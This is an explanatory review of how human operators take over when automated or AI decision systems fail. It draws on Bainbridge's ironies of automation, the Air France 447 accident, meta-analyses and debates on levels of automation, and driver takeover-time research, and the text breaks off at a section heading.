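# Manual takeover when an AI decision system fails: operators' skill, experience and workload

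## What does taking over from an automated decision system involve?

An AI decision system is software that uses artificial intelligence to recommend, choose or carry out decisions in a working process. Hospitals use such systems to flag patients who may be about to deteriorate, and insurers can use them to sort claims. These systems are a recent form of automation. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing a job that a person used to do. Autopilots and automatic controllers in chemical plants did this for decades before AI, and much of what researchers know about failures comes from these older systems.

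Most organisations keep an operator, such as a pilot, controller, clinician or clerk, who is responsible for the process when the automated system is not running it. In a takeover, the operator resumes work that the system had been doing. The operator has to notice that something is wrong, find out what state the work is in, decide what to do, do it by hand, and keep doing it until the system comes back.

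The EU AI Act relies on human oversight as a main safeguard, including people's ability to intervene and override the system. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that such frameworks list what overseers must do but barely address whether they realistically can.

### How systems fail

The operator's task depends on how the system has failed. In a total outage, the system stops working, so the failure is at least obvious. Some fertility clinics, for example, use AI that runs on remote servers to help time the injection that precedes egg collection. The 2026 review *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* points out that staff must return to manual protocols when the connection goes down. The treatment cannot be put on hold while they do so.

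When an automated system partly fails, the operator has to know exactly which functions have stopped working. For example, a hospital's software might still calculate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but no longer send the alert to the ward. An operator who doesn't know this could waste effort on work the system is still doing or leave necessary work undone.

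An integration failure is a breakdown in the links between an AI system and the data, displays, equipment or procedures around it, and it can happen even when the model runs perfectly. In radiology, for instance, other software has to send the correct images for each patient to the right AI tool, often by reading the labels attached to each scan. Those labels vary, change and are sometimes incomplete, according to a joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*. If a department renames a type of scan, the routing software may stop forwarding it, leaving the model with nothing to analyse.

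Lyell, Wang and Coiera (2023), in *More than algorithms*, analysed safety events that manufacturers and hospitals had reported to the US Food and Drug Administration about medical devices using machine learning. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the events. Problems with how people used the device made up only 7%, but were about four times as likely to cause harm. The figures cover only reported events, so they leave out any that nobody noticed.

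That gap matters because AI systems can fail silently, with no alarm and with wrong or missing output that looks normal. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after they went into use. Nobody altered the models, and they kept producing predictions. One estimated the risk that a patient would need intensive care within 24 hours. In the first six months, its ability to rank patients by risk barely changed, from 0.82 to 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Its risk estimates became less accurate over the same months, though they would have looked normal to a doctor. A measure of how well they matched actual outcomes, where 1 is ideal, fell from 1.01 to 0.88, and later to 0.71.

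The decline coincided with missing and late inputs, such as recent vital signs and laboratory results still pending when the model ran. An integration failure can therefore also be silent. Kopanitsa's data show an association and do not prove that the missing inputs caused the decline. However, the missing inputs were visible immediately, while the outcomes needed to check the predictions took from a day to eight weeks to arrive.

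When an automated system fails silently, the takeover starts when a person becomes suspicious, which may be long after the failure, so someone has to be monitoring the system. In the interviews behind *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), most institutions had only improvised ways of checking AI tools already in use, and a medical informatics chief recalled that about five years earlier nobody monitored anything. People do sometimes catch the problem and stop a system that is still running. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* (2024) recounts that hospitals had to switch off a widely used sepsis alert during the COVID-19 pandemic because it could not adapt to a changed patient population.

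### How much the machine had been doing

How much work returns to the operator also depends on how much of it the system had been doing. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed a framework that researchers still use. It divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

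A hospital monitor that alerts a nurse to an abnormal heart rate automates information gathering. Software that combines the heart rate with other symptoms to make a diagnosis automates the analysis. If the software also recommends a drug and a dose, it automates the choice of action, and a programmable pump that delivers the drug automates the action itself. A hospital can automate any of these without the others. For example, a doctor may choose the treatment after a fully automatic diagnosis, or diagnose the patient unaided and let software propose the treatment.

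Each stage also has levels of automation. A system that chooses actions can list several options, pick one and wait for approval, act unless somebody objects, or act without asking. The degree of automation is how much of the task the machine does, counting both the stages it covers and its level within each. It is a ranking rather than a measurement. A system that diagnoses and prescribes clearly does more than one that only diagnoses, but there is no agreed way to rank a fully automatic diagnosis against a weak suggestion about treatment.

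If the monitor fails, the nurse has to look at the patient more often. If a system that had been running all four stages fails, somebody has to examine, diagnose, prescribe and set the pump, perhaps without having thought about this patient all night. Psychologists describe what is missing as situation awareness: knowing what the process is doing now, what that means and what is likely to happen next. An operator who has not been controlling the process and has lost track of its state is out of the loop. (Whether people really do worse after a failure when the automation had been doing more is a question that experimenters have tested directly.)

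### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic explanation of why taking over from an automated system is hard. It deals mainly with industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge's starting point was that designers automate whatever they can work out how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The rest usually includes stepping in when the automatic control cannot cope.

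One requirement of taking over is the physical skill of controlling the process. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature, smoothly and with very few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot, correct, and overshoot the other way. They differ in the size and timing of each adjustment, and Bainbridge argued that these refinements suffer most when people stop practising. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may therefore have become inexperienced again. When a reading swings, such an operator also cannot tell whether the plant is faulty or their own last correction was clumsy. Each extra correction adds to their work.

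Operators also have to draw on their knowledge of the process to devise a strategy for an unusual situation, and people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Bainbridge gave the example of a school subject that her readers had passed an exam in and never thought about since. She thought classroom teaching does not solve this problem, because people develop such knowledge by using it and seeing the results.

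Taking over suddenly would be difficult even for an operator whose skills were fresh. A person controlling a process keeps a current mental picture of it, which consists less of raw readings than of predictions and decisions already made, and which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over without warning doesn't have that time, so if he must act quickly, he has to do so on minimal information.

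A takeover usually comes when something has gone wrong, so ordinary actions may not work. The operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. But automation has been making operators less skilled, and the failure brings a burst of extra work.

Watching the machine attentively is not a reliable way to catch failures. "Ironies of Automation" cites laboratory studies of vigilance showing that, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on something that hardly ever changes. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, and somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Automatic systems failed silently before AI too, because automatic control can compensate for a developing fault and hide it until it is too large to correct. The paper advises that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

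The people supervising the automated plants of her day had previously run them by hand, and she reported a concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators would not have. The same concern applies to an office that brings in an AI decision system today. A takeover drill in the second year tests people who used to do the work themselves, so a good result is little evidence of how well staff who join in the tenth year would perform.

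Bainbridge supported her argument with examples and other people's studies, and she did not measure how fast any skill decays. Some of her points also apply to AI better than others. For a clerk who goes back to judging insurance claims by hand, the point about timing hardly matters because he has no physical process to control, but the points about recall and about knowing where every case stands apply in full. Mitchell and colleagues extend her reasoning to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of a task on their own. They argue that an agent's stream of plans and intermediate results is often too long and too fast for its overseer to follow, which would leave that person with a poor picture from the start. Their paper is a position paper, and they describe the evidence on lasting loss of skill as still emerging.

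### Air France flight 447

An accident in 2009, which involved conventional automation and no AI, shows how quickly these difficulties can compound. The French investigation authority, BEA, reconstructed it second by second in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

An Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board, cruising at about 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. It was night, with some turbulence, and the captain had left the cockpit to rest. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the speed readings became inconsistent. At five seconds past 2:10, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. The autopilot had lost data it needed but had not malfunctioned, so this was an integration failure, and a noisy one. The flight computers kept working, but in a mode without the usual protection against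 stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.

The copilot at the controls took over at once. Within ten seconds he had raised the nose to 11 degrees, far too much at that altitude, and the aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. It lasted 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose, but the copilot flying kept raising it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, when the aircraft was already falling fast. It struck the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

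The two copilots had about 2,900 and 6,500 flying hours, but neither had trained at high altitude in manual handling or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The screen listed consequences of the disagreement between the speeds, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but no message identified the disagreement itself. BEA thinks the crew probably never understood that they faced a "simple" loss of airspeed information. The copilot may have kept the nose up partly because of guidance bars on the display. Another alarm was sounding for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The captain had not seen the sequence of events and had no time to question his colleagues about it.

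The flight 447 investigators documented training that the crew had never received, but they did not show that the pilots had lost a skill they once had. They attributed the accident to a combination of icing, surprise, poor coordination between the copilots, the design of the displays and the stall warning, and the industry's failure to learn from earlier crews who did not apply the airspeed procedure. More broadly, they criticized the assumption behind the safety design that a crew will always be able to control the aircraft first and then quickly diagnose the fault. The crew of flight 447 did not keep the aircraft under control, which made it impossible for them to diagnose the fault.

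Responsibility for the accident is still in dispute. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, reversing their 2023 acquittal. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the presiding judge held that the lower court had ignored the chain of causes in which the pilots acted. Both companies said they would appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026).

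### Four conditions

For a takeover to succeed, four conditions have to hold at the same moment.

The operator needs enough time to act between the failure and the point at which harm becomes unavoidable. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown was workable if the process could run without intervention for several minutes while someone worked out what was happening. For failures that unfold in seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. When the time available falls between these extremes, operators can gain time by using responses they have practised until they are automatic. If the failure is silent, some of the available time passes before anyone knows they need to act.

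The operator also needs an accurate picture of the process, including what the system had already done and which parts of it still work. The third condition is enough skill at the specific task they must take over, which may be one that never comes up on a normal day.

The last condition is enough manual capacity, meaning the amount of work the available staff can do per hour without the system, at an acceptable standard. Two pilots had one aircraft to fly, but in a hospital department or a claims office the work keeps arriving, and the system may have been handling far more of it than the people on duty could. Extra time can make up for a poor understanding of the situation, since an operator who can pause can look things up, but it doesn't make up for a shortage of staff, because the queue keeps growing.

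## Do people perform worse after a failure when automation had been doing more?

A person can lose track of a process within an hour, so experimenters can test in an afternoon whether people cope worse with a machine's failure when it had been doing more of the task. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris did this in 1995 with a navigation task and an expert system, a form of AI common at the time that works from rules written by people. The levels of automation ranged from no help to a system that decided and acted alone. At the levels in between, the system recommended an option, acted once the person agreed, or acted unless the person objected.

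When the expert system failed and people had to decide for themselves, Endsley and Kiris measured how long the decisions took and how well people understood the situation. Low situation awareness was associated with slow decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept, and they lost less at intermediate levels of automation than under full automation. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss partly to a shift from active to passive thinking, since someone who watches a system make decisions has less reason to work through the information behind them.

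Endsley's next experiment on the subject, with David Kaber, did not fit well with the idea that designers should automate up to a medium level and keep the person involved. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), people carried out a task that kept changing as they worked. This time more automation went with better situation awareness and, surprisingly, higher workload. It made almost no difference to how well people did when they had to take over.

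### Combining 18 experiments

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 small experiments with conflicting findings, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They tested the prediction that more automation improves results while it works and makes them worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

One experiment might record how fast people found a fault and another how far a reading strayed from its target, and few of the original papers gave the size of their effects. Onnasch and colleagues therefore converted the data to ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, starting at 0 for manual work. They then ranked the results from worst to best, treating two conditions as tied unless the difference was statistically significant.

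Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. Take every possible pair of conditions. A pair is concordant if the condition with more automation had the better result, and discordant if it had the worse one. Without ties,

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means more automation always went with better results, and −1 means it always went with worse ones. Ties shrink the denominator. Suppose an experiment compares three systems, and people do significantly worse after the most automated one fails than after either of the others fails, with the other two tied on results. There are two discordant pairs and no concordant ones. All three pairs differ in automation and two differ in results, so the denominator is √(3 × 2), or about 2.45, and tau is −2 / 2.45, or about −0.82.

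Onnasch and colleagues averaged these values across experiments and tested whether each average differed from zero in the direction they had predicted. "Return-to-manual performance" means how well people did the main task by hand after the automation had broken down completely.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Reported p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
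| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

All four signs fit the lumberjack effect. The meta-analysis provides evidence about the direction of the effect but almost none about its size. An experiment with only two conditions can score only 1, 0 or −1, so a one-second delay and a one-minute delay both count as −1 if they are statistically significant. An average of −.337 therefore does not mean that people performed a third worse.

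The workload result is also weaker than it appears in the table. The test statistic is −1.284, which with 12 experiments corresponds to a one-tailed p of about .11, rather than the .056 in the paper. Six of the experiments found lower workload with more automation, two found higher workload and four found no relation. The experiments measured workload while the system was running, so the result doesn't show how much work people have to do when it stops.

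Return-to-manual performance, the row that matters most for takeovers, has the fewest experiments. Nine of the 18 measured it, and their results were mixed. In five, people did worse after more automation. Three showed little or no relation, and one showed a modest relation in the opposite direction. The individual values range from −1 to .333.

### Where the trade-off may become steep

Onnasch and colleagues suggest that the trade-off is strongest when automation goes from analysing information to choosing an action. For example, software that warns a controller that two aircraft are converging leaves the controller to decide which one should turn, while software that names the aircraft and the heading takes over that decision. In the six experiments that compared systems on both sides of this line, the average tau was .68 for performance while the automation worked and −.90 for return-to-manual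 performance.

More automation could plausibly make people perform worse after a failure, because people remember what they work out for themselves better than what they are given (the generation effect). An operator who has been approving the software's choices may therefore have a poorer idea of the state of the process than one who has chosen every action.

However, only two of those six experiments measured return-to-manual performance, and both came from Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey's own group in Berlin. Their scores were −.816 and −1. Onnasch and colleagues also found the boundary by searching results they already had, so it is a good hypothesis for the next experiment rather than an established threshold. They advised having people choose and carry out at least some actions wherever a return to manual work is a serious concern. They did not think a medium level of automation was safe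 in itself, because they read the data as showing that each extra step of automation added some risk.

It may not be obvious which side of this boundary an AI tool is on. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that AI meant to support a decision often automates it unintentionally, leaving the decision-maker as a passive supervisor. If they are right, a hospital could install an AI tool as an adviser and have the same problems returning to manual work as it would with a system that decides. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test what happens when an AI system fails.

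Even a steep trade-off would not always be a reason to automate less. Suppose a more automated system saves a claims office ten hours of work on each day it works, and fails on one working day in 250. The office still saves time overall unless the extra automation adds more than 2,490 hours of work to the day of the failure. Doing this calculation for a real workplace would require knowing how much worse the failure becomes, in hours, errors or injuries, which ranks don't show.

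### The test with nuclear crews

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, looked at the other four. One used airline pilots, one used air traffic controllers and two used military personnel, though in one of the military experiments the task had nothing to do with the participants' expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning saw no consistent pattern. More automation improved performance in one experiment, worsened it in another and made no difference in two. The controllers did no worse at returning to manual work after more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the lumberjack effect might hold for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but doubted that it held for complex professional work.

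Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested this themselves in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, using licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant and its control room. Eight crews each worked under four conditions, from a fully manual version of a computerised system for following operating procedures to versions that did progressively more of the work.

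Each session began with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief system, which took about half an hour and involved opening and closing 16 small pilot valves. One of them failed, which left a relief valve stuck open. The crew was supposed to notice this and close the block valve, a second valve in the same line. Later, a disturbance occurred elsewhere in the plant, such as a leak or a pump trip, and the pressure relief system operated again. The crew then had to close the block valve quickly, or the plant would cool too fast and lose coolant. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, and the stuck valve caused the same problem again.

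Crews responded to the failure about as quickly and as well at every degree of automation, and their workload didn't change either. Their situation awareness was better with more automation, which is the opposite of the lumberjack prediction.

But the operators themselves felt that they cooperated less well with the automation, and were further out of the loop, as it did more. These ratings come from *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning, and neither result looks like chance.

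The slides also describe an earlier experiment with a computerised procedure system. With more automation, people worked through routine procedures more efficiently and handled failures just as well, but most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone. The researchers' 2009 study, also described in the slides, was closer to a takeover. Automation brought a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. Plant experts searched the results for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop. They flagged 17 probable cases but, on closer analysis, did not find the poor performance they had expected. The study didn't vary the degree of automation, so it cannot show whether less automation would have led to better takeovers.

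### Did the experiment test the right failure?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, welcomed a study with real operators but rejected its conclusion. Their main objection is that the study did not properly test the lumberjack effect, which concerns people who lose the system that has been helping them or get bad advice from it. In the simulator, a valve stuck but the procedure system kept working. Software that helps people follow procedures might well help them deal with a stuck valve, and better software might help more, so on this reading it is no surprise that the crews with more automation did not do worse.

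The critics also pointed out that Jamieson and Skraaning had not measured routine performance, which is one half of the supposed trade-off. Eight crews per condition might be too few to detect a difference in the other half, performance after a failure. They thought the operators' own ratings deserved more weight, since the operators had been asked directly about being out of the loop.

To measure situation awareness, the experimenters asked operators after each scenario to rate how important various plant readings had been, then compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Situation awareness in the usual sense requires knowing whether it is open, so the objection seems largely right. The measured rise in situation awareness is therefore weak evidence that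 more automation gives crews a better understanding of the plant's state at the moment of a failure, though it hardly supports the claim that more automation worsens their understanding.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions. Their best answer was to the criticism that the sample was too small. They added two more scenarios from the same series of experiments, which by their calculation gave the analysis a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they had assumed. There was still no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). Even this analysis could have missed a small effect, but the original result was probably not just due to having only eight crews.

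They also had an answer about the valve. The procedure system would not move to the next step until the plant met certain conditions, and the stuck valve prevented this, so the automation could not continue. That resembles an integration failure, and even Endsley, who rejects most of the study, accepts that many real automation failures look like this. The crews therefore faced a kind of automation failure, but not a system that had vanished or was giving them wrong instructions, which are the cases that an organisation planning for an AI outage would worry about most.

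### The 2024 exchange

In 2024, the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to what counts as a failure. Skraaning and Jamieson opened it with *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) and replied to the fifteen commentaries that followed. They argued that experimenters almost always stage the same event, in which a function suddenly disappears for no apparent reason. In aviation accidents, by contrast, a faulty sensor can feed bad data to a system that then behaves exactly as designed, or two automatic systems can work against each other.

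In a commentary, Kanaan and Donmez checked 164 studies of automated driving and found only two that staged a systemic failure of this kind, while many used much the same takeover scenario. Integration failures are common in real systems, but experiments on how people cope with failures rarely include them.

Endsley defended the lumberjack effect in her commentary. She suspected that crews who had already met one stuck valve would be ready for the next. She also thought that working through a checklist with few competing demands was unlikely to push operators out of the loop, and that clear displays might have helped. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had randomised the order of the conditions and that the operators had plenty of other problems to deal with at the same time. They added that the crews had not simply learned the solution, since some discovered the block valve, some tried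 less useful approaches, and some never solved the problem.

Endsley argued more generally that more automation makes trouble after a failure more likely, and that a few studies without trouble do not refute this. She listed circumstances that change the probability, including competing tasks, training and display design. Skraaning and Jamieson objected that the model, as its supporters had stated it, contains no such exceptions. They wanted those supporters to either demonstrate the effect in realistic work or revise the model.

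Endsley's version is easier to believe but less useful to a manager. If the outcome depends on so many other things, an organisation can't predict how its own staff will cope without a system just from how much of the work the system does, and would have to test them.

She also classed 58% of the cases in a list of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents as involving people who were out of the loop or had poor situation awareness. This is good evidence that the problem occurs among professionals, but poor evidence about whether more automation makes it worse, because the list contains no comparable flights with less automation and leaves out every flight on which automation prevented an accident.

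Shayne Loft, a psychologist who runs similar experiments, recommended applying Bayesian methods to both the nuclear study and earlier studies with experts. These methods can measure how strong the evidence is that an effect is absent, which the usual tests cannot do even when they fail to find one. Loft also took the operators' complaints about the automation seriously. Experienced people manage their workload by changing how they work, and they can tell when they are close to their limit, so the operators may have sensed that a harder failure would have overwhelmed them, even though this one did not. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that the complaints might only reflect a new and unfamiliar system, and the data cannot settle which explanation is right.

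### What a short experiment can detect

Slides published by NASA give three reasons why people cope badly when automation fails: they may not notice that something is wrong, they may notice but not understand the problem, or they may have used the automation for so long that they have lost the skill to do the task manually.

Short experiments are well suited to studying the first two. If a student who learned a task that morning does worse by hand after an hour of automation than after an hour of manual work, years of disuse cannot be the reason. She has lost track of the process, stopped paying attention, or missed an hour of practice that the manual group got. Endsley and Kiris were studying this kind of short-term loss when they found slow decisions and poor situation awareness together.

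For the same reason, these experiments on students cannot show what happens to somebody who has not done the task in ten years. The crews in the nuclear study held current licences and had not spent their careers relying on the procedure system, so their good performance is no evidence about the people Bainbridge worried about, operators who have spent years monitoring machines.

Short experiments probably also underestimate the effect of surprise. Loft notes that most of them stage several failures in one session, and people are often poor at detecting the first failure but get better at detecting later ones. In a workplace where the system fails once a year, almost every failure is the first that somebody there has faced. But laboratory results could also be too pessimistic, because professionals may have much more knowledge than students to fall back on when the automation fails. Nobody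 knows how far these biases cancel out. To find out, researchers would need professionals who had used a system for years, a comparable group who had used it less, and a failure that neither group expected.

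## How long does it take a person to regain control?

Even a skilled takeover fails if it comes too late, so an organisation needs to know both how well its operators would perform and how long they would take to regain control.

A takeover has four steps. The operator has to notice the failure, understand the situation, choose and make a first action, and then stabilise the process. The operator is fast enough if

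time to notice + time to understand + time to act + time to stabilise + safety margin < time from failure to harm

The margin allows for mistakes and for errors in the estimates. Adding up the times for each step can overstate the total time needed, because the steps sometimes overlap. For example, a driver may brake before he knows what is in front of him, and braking may be enough. There is less overlap in a claims office, where a clerk can't correct the system's wrong decisions until she knows which ones they are.

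In an example with invented numbers, an AI system sets the dose of disinfectant at a waterworks, and a broken data link makes it add too little. Unsafe water will reach the first homes 20 minutes after the link breaks.

| Step | Alarm sounds at once | Alarm sounds 6 minutes late |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | 2 min | 8 min |
| Understand the situation | 6 min | 6 min |
| Choose and make the first action | 3 min | 3 min |
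| Stabilise the process | 4 min | 4 min |
| Total | 15 min | 21 min |
| Total with a 3-minute margin | 18 min | 24 min |

With a prompt alarm, the operator finishes five minutes before the unsafe water arrives. If the alarm depends on a sensor further down the pipe and sounds six minutes late, the same operator finishes one minute after the water arrives. Training that cut the time to understand the situation from six minutes to four would reduce the total with the late alarm to 19 minutes, leaving only one minute of margin. A drill that began with the alarm would not reveal the delay, because the operator takes 15 minutes from the alarm in both cases.

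### Noticing a failure that raises no alarm

The time to notice a silent failure depends on whether somebody looks at the output and sees that something is wrong. One way to think about this comes from models of how drivers react. According to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), reviewers of this research consider evidence-accumulation models the most promising. In these models, a person gathers evidence of a problem until it reaches a threshold, and then acts. In the simplest version, where evidence arrives at a steady rate,

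time to decide = threshold / rate of evidence

An operator who gathers evidence of a failure half as fast takes twice as long to notice it. A loud alarm provides almost all the evidence at once, while a risk score that is slightly too low provides very little, and a nurse who glances at the score twice in a shift gathers that evidence slowly.

People also look less carefully at a machine that usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in 1993 with a flight simulation that had no AI. Participants steered, managed fuel and monitored an automatic system that was supposed to detect engine faults. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and kept changing for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability caught about 33% of the faults it missed, compared with 82% for those whose system varied. When participants only had to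 watch the engine readings, they caught almost all the missed faults with either system.

So people can monitor a machine, at least for a short time, but they do it badly when other work competes for their attention, and most operators have other work. The experiment may understate the problem, because participants were regularly reminded that the system was fallible, which wouldn't happen with a system that fails once a year. Even the more reliable version of the constant system missed about one fault in eight.

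Giving operators less to do is only a partial solution. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns in its guidance on control room staffing (NRC 2016) that too little work can also lead to inattention, causing people to delay or overlook tasks. It is particularly concerned about highly automated plants, where the operator mainly watches.

With AI decision systems, noticing the failure can take far longer than the other three steps. In the healthcare organisation that Kopanitsa studied, staff who relied only on patients' outcomes to detect a failure could have waited weeks, so the difference between taking over in ten minutes and in an hour would hardly have mattered.

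### How fast drivers respond

Researchers have measured takeovers most thoroughly in driving. At level 2 of driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road all the time. At level 3, the driver may do something else, such as read, but must take over when the car issues a takeover request. Takeover time usually means the time from the request, or from the appearance of a hazard, until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. It doesn't include the time the driver then needs to stabilise the car.

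*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest summary of the earlier research. It covers 129 studies published between 2000 and 2018, with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times. Those averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Much of this range reflects how much time the drivers had. Drivers took 0.87 seconds in an experiment where they had to brake for a bright red stop sign, and almost 20 seconds in one that gave them a 60-second countdown. A driver who isn't in a hurry checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat before taking over. Takeover times therefore reflect what people choose to do as well as what they are able to do, and a long time may mean that the driver was being careful.

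Drivers take longer to take over when they have more warning, but they use only part of the extra time. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) cites earlier meta-analyses in which each extra second of warning added 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the takeover time. If that held over a longer range, ten more seconds of warning would give the driver seven or eight more seconds after first touching the controls.

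Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model to separate the effects of different conditions. In their reference case, a vehicle at automation level 3 or above makes an urgent takeover request with a sound. The driver is looking at something else but not holding it, and doesn't have to allow for other traffic. The table shows the average takeover time the model predicts when one condition changes.

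| Condition | Predicted average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Reference case | 2.15 s |
| Driver has to watch the road (level 2) | 1.62 s |
| Request also vibrates | 1.80 s |
| Driver has no visual task | 1.95 s |
| Driver has to allow for other traffic | 2.58 s |
| Request makes no sound | 2.66 s |
| Driver is holding a device | 2.71 s |
| Request is moderately urgent | 2.75 s |
| Request is not urgent | 3.43 s |

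The effects on takeover time multiply because the model predicts its logarithm. Holding a device multiplies the time by about 1.26, and other traffic multiplies it by about 1.20, so a driver holding a device with other traffic nearby would take about 3.25 seconds on average.

Drivers would probably take longer than these times to respond to a rare, unexpected failure. They were about one second faster on their second takeover in an experiment, and most of the studies tested the same people under several conditions. Nearly all of the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded, who are the most likely to crash.

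That omission matters most for silent failures. Drivers who got no takeover request and had to spot the hazard themselves were only about 0.6 seconds slower than those who got one. But this comparison includes only drivers who responded, in experiments where something visible happened on the road ahead. It doesn't show how long people take to notice a failure they can't see, or how many never notice.

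The average takeover time is also the wrong measure for a safety test, because it doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. If drivers have five seconds and take three on average, some may still need eight. Zhang and colleagues found that times varied more between drivers in conditions with longer averages, but they warned against using their results to decide how much time is safe.

Newer research has not produced a better single estimate than the 2019 meta-analysis. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, gives the same average of 2.72 seconds and the same range. The exact match suggests that these figures come from the meta-analysis and don't independently confirm it. The review also warns that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

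More recent work puts more emphasis on the variation between drivers. Most researchers still report averages, according to the 2026 study of naturalistic driving, which cites times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for non-urgent takeovers, with a long tail of slow responses. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton studied such takeovers with 26 drivers, who either monitored the system or read a newspaper until it asked them to resume control. The readers took significantly longer. Some engineers now want to adjust the warning time to the circumstances instead of giving everyone the same number of seconds, an approach that *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) explores in a driving simulator.

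### From the first touch to steady driving

A driver who has touched the wheel may still be far from driving well. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) measured what happened over the following minute, using data from 37 experienced drivers in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. The simulated car drove itself along a motorway at up to 70 miles per hour, using conventional controllers for speed and steering rather than AI.

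In one drive, the automation switched off after every six minutes. In another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds or more. Each time, the driver had to steer and control the speed for a minute before the automation came back on.

For the first ten seconds or so, the drivers made few steering corrections. Then corrections rose sharply and the car wandered more within its lane. Steering and lane position became steady only after about 35 to 40 seconds, whether or not the driver could predict when the automation would switch off. Drivers who could predict it, because it switched off on a fixed schedule, did look at the road more consistently. Those who lost the automation because they were looking away kept shifting their gaze for up to 40 seconds.

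The car kept its position in the lane best during the first ten seconds, when the drivers had barely begun to steer, presumably because the automation had left it centred and pointing in the right direction. An observer who stopped measuring then could have concluded that the takeover had gone perfectly. Similarly, the first hour after an AI system fails in an office may look calm because staff are still working through cases that the system had already prepared.

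The 40 seconds is not a fixed human limit. Merat and colleagues didn't compare these drivers with people who had driven by hand throughout, and there was no emergency at the handover. The drivers had also used the simulator in two earlier studies, so beginners might need longer. But if regaining control of a steady process takes even half that time, a test that stops at the first touch of the controls misses most of the takeover.

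Later work also measures the quality of a driver's response separately from its speed. Zhang and colleagues note that several experimenters found fast but dangerous responses, with violent braking or steering, when drivers had little time or a heavy mental load. Researchers therefore also record how hard drivers brake, how sharply the car moves sideways and how close it comes to a collision. The naturalistic driving study cites evidence that these results depend partly on how well the driver understands the situation. A fast response can mean that the driver acted before understanding it.

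### What the rules for automated cars require

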